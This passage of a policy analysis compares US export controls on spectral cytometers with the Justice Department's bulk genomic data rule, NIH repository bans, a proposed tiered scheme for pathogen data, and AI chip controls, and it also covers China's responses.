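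A patent dispute will make Cytek's 2026 accounts even harder to interpret. In August 2026, a Delaware jury found that Cytek had infringed a patent held by its competitor Beckman Coulter. Law360's *Cytek Hit With $56M Verdict For Infringing Cell-Sorting Patent* gives the damages as $56 million in its headline but roughly $36 million in its summary.

Cytek filed its own complaint on 8 October, asking the US International Trade Commission to act against imports of certain spectral cytometers and their components. The complaint named Beckman Coulter and its subsidiary in Suzhou, China, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *外国企业对特定光谱流式细胞仪系统及其组件提起337调查申请* (2026). This suggests that an American-owned factory in China makes spectral cytometers, or important parts of them, and ships them to the United States. If so, some of the manufacturing skill that 3E069 is meant to keep out of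 China is already there, in American-owned as well as Chinese companies.

### License figures, trade data and enforcement

BIS expected about 1,170 more license applications a year. It does not appear to have published how many it received for 3A069 and 3E069, or how many it refused. Those figures would help, but a small number of refusals could mean either that the rule has little effect or that exporters who expect to be refused do not apply.

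Public trade statistics are of little use here because they sort goods by tariff code, and the codes do not separate a cytometer with 30 detectors from one with 20. BIS has better information from the export filings that the rule requires for Country Group D. Publishing a yearly total by country would let outsiders see whether exports to China stopped, shrank or moved to other destinations, while revealing little about any one company. The total would still leave out instruments that American companies build in China or Singapore.

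No enforcement case over these instruments seems to have become public. This is weak evidence that exporters are complying, since investigations often take years. Miller & Chevalier describes several cases about other goods, some of which are relevant to the questions that instrument makers face.

Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million. It had moved the assembly and testing of partly American-made machines to South Korea after a customer was added to the Entity List. Its compliance staff treated the finished machines as Korean, but BIS treated them as American. BIS could also treat a cytometer as American if a company built most of it in Fremont and finished it in Singapore.

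The German company Bosch received a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026 because its subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with sensors and software made in plants whose equipment was a direct product of American technology. That case fell under a special rule for Huawei, but the national security version that could cover cytometers also depends on how the factory is equipped. Bosch reported the violations itself, which fits the suspicion that BIS would have trouble discovering on its own that a small instrument factory uses such equipment.

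In a third case, the software company Cadence Design Systems faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million, partly because it had reason to know that a customer was an alias of a Chinese military university. This may be the most practical warning of the three, because university laboratories are among the main buyers of cytometers. The warning applies even to instruments that 3A069 does not cover.

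Restrictions on particular buyers could become more important than 3A069 for many sales. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Under this rule, selling even a simple cytometer to a subsidiary of a listed BGI unit would require a license. BIS suspended the rule within two months, during trade negotiations with China, and moved its effective date to 10 November 2026.

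BIS is also putting more money into enforcement. Miller & Chevalier reports an increase of $44 million for the 2026 fiscal year and a request for $215 million more in 2027, which would more than double the enforcement staff. Although the rule's key terms leave much open, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry.

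### China's measures

On 4 February 2025, 19 days after the US rule took effect, China's commerce ministry put Illumina, the leading American maker of DNA sequencers, on its "unreliable entity list". On 4 March it barred Illumina from exporting sequencers to China. New US tariffs on Chinese goods began on both days, so the measures look more like a response to the tariffs than to the control on cytometers.

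DNA sequencers are the most important type of equipment because they produced most of the data used to train the leading biological models. For a time, the Chinese government stopped its own laboratories from getting new Illumina sequencers, a restriction BIS had not tried to impose. The laboratories could probably manage without them, since MGI Tech makes sequencers in China and the Illumina machines already installed could keep running. The ban suggests that officials did not expect a serious loss, though a political decision in a trade dispute is weak evidence of what Chinese scientists can do without. The ministry appears to have lifted the ban in November 2025, during a truce in the dispute, while leaving Illumina on the list.

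In October 2026 the ministry turned to technology leaving China, adding 40 items in AI, biotechnology and solar power to a list that exporters must register in advance, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. The items seem to correspond to a draft catalog of controlled technologies published at the same time, with 23 entries on AI and five on biomedicine. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that registration applies until a final catalog takes effect.

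The catalog could matter to foreign drug companies that license technology from Chinese partners, because those deals may have to wait for a registration now and perhaps for a license later. It does not affect whether a laboratory in Shanghai can buy a cytometer. For AI, the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, as AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). US export law has a similar exclusion for published information, so a biological model that a laboratory in either country has released openly would largely fall outside both sets of controls.

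## Controlling the data or the computing power instead, 2025 and 2026

Eight days before BIS issued its rule on cytometers, the Justice Department published one on biological data itself. The rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), bans or restricts many commercial transfers of Americans' personal data to six countries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. *Data Security*, the department's overview of the program, describes the program's terms as "what are effectively export controls".

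The Justice Department had much the same worry as BIS, although it restricted existing data instead of the machines that can produce more. It wrote that adversaries could use data on Americans' proteins and RNA to train AI systems for military purposes, and that genomic data could help them develop biological weapons.

### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

The rule applies to human genomic data once a dataset covers 100 Americans, counting anyone in the United States as American. The threshold is 1,000 for data on proteins, on RNA and on the chemical marks that affect which genes are active. The department adds up everything that passes between the same two parties over 12 months, so a seller can't avoid the rule by splitting a dataset into batches. If a dataset combines several kinds of data, the lowest threshold applies. One person interviewed for a government study said that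 research on proteins and RNA almost always involves genomic data too, so 100 is probably the threshold that matters most.

Above these limits, US companies may not sell the data to a buyer in the six countries, or provide access to it through a service contract, a job or an investment. The ban applies even if names are removed from the data. It also covers blood and tissue samples from which someone could derive the data, unless the recipient will use them only for medical care. According to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Personal Data Rule* (2026), a company can often share other health data through a service contract, job or investment if it adopts government security measures, but no security measure makes a covered transfer of bulk genomic or protein data legal.

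It is unclear how the rule treats measurements from the instruments that BIS controls. The Justice Department defines protein data as the result of a "systems-level analysis", so data from top-down proteomics would usually qualify. Data from a 40-color cytometry panel may not, because the panel measures only a tiny fraction of a cell's proteins. If it doesn't, it is probably ordinary health data, with a limit of 10,000 people and the option of security measures. The Justice Department may therefore control the data from a spectral cytometer less strictly than BIS controls the cytometer.

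The rule also leaves out data that anyone can lawfully get from an open repository, and most of the data behind the leading biological models came from public collections. It does not cover data on people outside the United States unless they are Americans. A hospital in Shanghai could therefore apparently have its own patients' cells measured in Boston without breaking this rule, and BIS's rule seems to allow it too. An unpaid exchange between scientists also seems to fall outside the rule, which covers sales, licenses and certain kinds of contract.

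Another gap concerns AI models. In one of the department's examples, an American subsidiary of a foreign company trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and licenses it to its parent. The licensing is illegal if the chatbot can reproduce the data. But the department concedes that licensing a chatbot does not necessarily give access to its training data, so a company could probably legally send China a model that has learned general patterns from the data without memorizing individual records.

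The Department of Justice is more lenient than BIS about foreigners in the United States. Under *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), the codified version of the department's rule, a Chinese citizen living in Boston normally counts as a US person and can work with the data. BIS would require an employer to get a license before showing the same person a new production drawing for a cytometer.

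Beforehand, the rule seemed likely to disrupt little research. A November 2024 study by the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a government-funded research center, found that no existing collaboration with the six countries shared enough data to fall under the rule. It found one active clinical trial that had more than 100 participants, collected genomic and RNA data and had a site in China. The department acknowledged that the study was limited, and because it surveyed existing projects, it couldn't count new ones that the rule would prevent.

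All parts of the rule have been in effect since 6 October 2025, according to White & Case (2026). Morgan Lewis describes a conflict between the US rule and Chinese law that may discourage joint research more than the US rule alone would. To comply with the US rule, an American partner may want to keep a joint project's data on American servers and limit who can see it. But Chinese rules on human genetic resources give the Chinese partner a right to all the data and require a backup in China.

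### The NIH repositories

The Justice Department exempted work done under US government grants and contracts, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) soon closed that gap for its own collections. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 2 April, barred institutions in the same six countries from using its controlled-access repositories, starting on 4 April. Researchers must apply to get data from these repositories, usually because it describes individual patients.

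The NIH ban applies however few people a dataset covers, so a Chinese university cannot get even a small one. The ban covers 21 databases, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred from NIH* (2025). They include a major collection linking genetic variants to traits and diseases, and a cancer database that scientists in China used heavily. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was also ending projects already under way (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). NIH has also restricted the use of this data in generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Enhancing Security Measures NIH Controlled Access Data*. That restriction is closer to BIS's stated concern than a ban by country is.

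NIH did not close its open archives, such as GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences, so a developer in Beijing can still download the kind of data that trained the leading genome models. The developer loses access to data that links people's genes to their illnesses, which is useful for medicine and perhaps for predicting how soldiers respond to stress or injury. China has over a billion people and can collect such data itself, but it would need years to match collections that follow the same patients for decades.

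The ban probably harms science more per dataset than the Justice Department's rule does. NIH built these repositories so that outside researchers could reuse the data, and a cancer researcher in Shanghai who had spent two years on an analysis could lose access with two days' notice. Yicai's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Intl Cooperation Projects* reports that Chinese geneticists and cancer researchers expected the ban to damage important collaborations. In September 2025, NIH extended the policy to physical material by setting security rules for human samples that its funds help to collect or store (NIH, 2025).

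### A proposal to restrict some pathogen data

The Justice Department excluded pathogen data from its definition of human biological data after a commenter stressed the importance of pathogen data for public health. Some biosecurity researchers think part of that data most needs protecting. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) argued this in *Science*, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. The article has 12 authors, including Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University's law school and Jaspreet Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. More than 100 researchers had earlier endorsed the general idea of data controls, though not the scheme proposed in the article, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

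*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels by how much it could add to a dangerous capability in an AI model. Six of its nine authors also wrote the *Science* article.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed, with a record of who uses it |
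| 2 | Measured traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Measured traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approved uses only, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Traits of variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

In a secure environment, researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. For the most hazardous data, they could not take away the trained model either. England uses a system of this kind, OpenSAFELY, for health records, but nobody seems to have operated one at the scale of a large AI training run.

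The evidence for the proposal includes more than Evo 2's poor performance on the viruses its developers had left out. When some of the same researchers trained the model further on viruses of that kind, it became better at predicting related sequences it had not seen. This supports the claim that the data matters, but it also shows that leaving public data out of a model is a safeguard only until someone else trains the model on that data.

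For that reason, the proposal covers only newly created data. Viral sequences already in public archives would stay there. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to every scientist in the United States, including those without government funding. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear definitions, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, because researchers have waited months for access to some NIH data.

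The scheme treats measurements of what a virus does as more dangerous than its sequence alone, on the assumption that cells and bodies are too complicated for a model to predict those effects from the sequence. That assumption may turn out to be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences only. They accept that they would have to revise the framework if that approach keeps improving, because the higher levels would then protect data that a developer no longer needs.

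Another objection is that scientists most need to share data about a dangerous virus quickly during an outbreak. The proposal would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That seems sensible, but the first weeks matter a great deal, and officials may not yet agree that the outbreak is significant.

The proposal would also do little about a foreign military that makes its own measurements and never publishes them. A control on instruments has an advantage here in principle, because it can affect data that no American ever holds. But the relevant experiments mostly need DNA sequencers and simple cell sorters, which 3A069 does not cover.

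### Why chips were easier to control

Advanced AI chips come from few companies. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design many of the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. A new manufacturer would need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The United States therefore needed only a few governments to cooperate on chip controls. To control cytometers, it would also have to deal with manufacturers in China.

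Their performance is also easy to measure. BIS uses a figure called total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers involved

Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. AMD's MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion, for a TPP of about 20,900. Someone with the chip and a test program can check these figures. A cytometer's detector count is just as easy to check, but it is a much weaker indicator of how useful the machine's data will be for training a model.

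Chips also go out of date quickly. A chip bought in 2022 still works, but a developer who relies on it needs far more chips and electricity than a rival with the 2026 model. China's existing stock therefore loses value each year relative to new chips. A good dataset does not age this way, and sequences that biologists deposited in 2005 are still useful for training.

The chip controls can still be evaded. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert American-assembled AI servers to China (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The charges are allegations, but they show that investigators can at least look for missing servers, whereas nobody can count the diverted copies of a dataset.

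### The 2026 changes to the chip controls

On 15 January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the TPP limit is just above the MI325X's TPP.

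Under the conditions, the exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and that the chips it ships to China and Macau will have no more than half the total computing power of those it has shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. Military users may not receive the chips or use them remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

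That last condition addresses much the same copying problem that BIS has with cytometers in civilian laboratories. BIS could license a cytometer for a hospital on condition that the hospital does not pass its measurements to the military. This condition would be hard to enforce because an inspector can't see a file being copied, but a trained model can be copied unseen too, and BIS accepted that risk for chips.

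A spectral cytometer for a children's hospital in Shanghai therefore faces a stricter review policy than an H200 for a commercial data center in the same city. This still appears to be true in December 2026. BIS does not seem to have changed the policy for cytometers, and its summary of the November chip rule does not mention restoring a presumption of denial for the H200.

The comparison is imperfect because case-by-case review does not guarantee approval, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for faster chips and for chips that reach China through a third country. But the difference is hard to defend on AI grounds, since computing power clearly makes models more capable and there is little evidence that cytometry data does. BIS justified the January change as necessary to preserve American leadership in AI, and an instrument maker could make a similar argument about leadership in biotechnology.

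BIS also makes some allowance for foreign suppliers in its chip controls that it does not make for cytometers. Under separate restrictions on chips and equipment for supercomputers and chip factories, it appears to review an application case by case if an unrestricted foreign product performs the same function. The US-China Business Council had asked for more than this in its comments on the laboratory equipment rule. A similar clause for cytometers would let an exporter point to a Chinese or Japanese model and question what a refusal would achieve, though the exporter would still need a license.

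Before the November 2026 rule tightened the chip controls, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent them from a data center abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the exporter knows that it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. BIS also reviews these applications case by case, and exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

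The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report to BIS. Chips going to these five countries now face tighter controls than the laboratory equipment, because an exporter can usually send a spectral cytometer to Singapore or Brazil under License Exception GBS.

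BIS has not closed the corresponding gap for instruments. A Chinese drug company can pay a laboratory in Singapore to measure its samples on an American cytometer, and 3A069 does not require a license for the service. A cytometer is less convenient to use remotely than a chip, because someone has to ship blood or cells and living samples may not survive the trip. But laboratories can preserve many samples by freezing or fixing them, and can send the measurements back as a file.

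### Instruments, data and chips on five tests

| Test | Controlled instruments | Biological data | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is supply concentrated? | Partly: several American makers, but also Japanese and Chinese ones | Mostly no, though one body may hold a unique patient collection | Yes: few designers, and one main manufacturer |
| Can a buyer substitute something else? | Often: a foreign model, a simpler cytometer or a DNA sequencer | Easily for common sequences, with difficulty for long-term patient records or new experiments | Only at a cost: more of the older chips, or rented ones |
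| Is there a measurable threshold? | 26 detectors for some cytometers, but no number for spectral design or mass spectrometers | A number of people for human data, but nothing as exact for pathogen data | Yes, and a laboratory can test it |
| What has already spread? | Many machines, which will work for years | Public archives, which nobody can recall | Many chips, which fall behind within a few years |
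| What does it cost ordinary science? | A lot for the buyers affected, since most uses are medical | A lot for a ban by country, less for a narrow rule on pathogens | Less for most biologists, who seldom need the fastest chips |

Chips do best on the first three tests and reasonably well on the other two. The instruments do worst on substitution, probably the most important test, and somewhat better on what has already spread. Refusing access to a public dataset prevents nothing, but refusing a laboratory a new cytometer prevents some measurements if the laboratory can't get them another way.

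The column for data covers both old and new data, which differ greatly. Controls on published sequences would fail nearly every test. Controls on an unpublished set of measurements on a dangerous virus would do much better, because perhaps one laboratory has the data, few others could safely repeat the work, and no copies are in circulation. They would also burden only a small group of researchers, most of whom could still use the data in a secure environment. Data controls still lack a threshold as clear as the one for chips. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest basing it on the family of virus, the trait measured and the amount of data, but they have not yet proposed any numbers.
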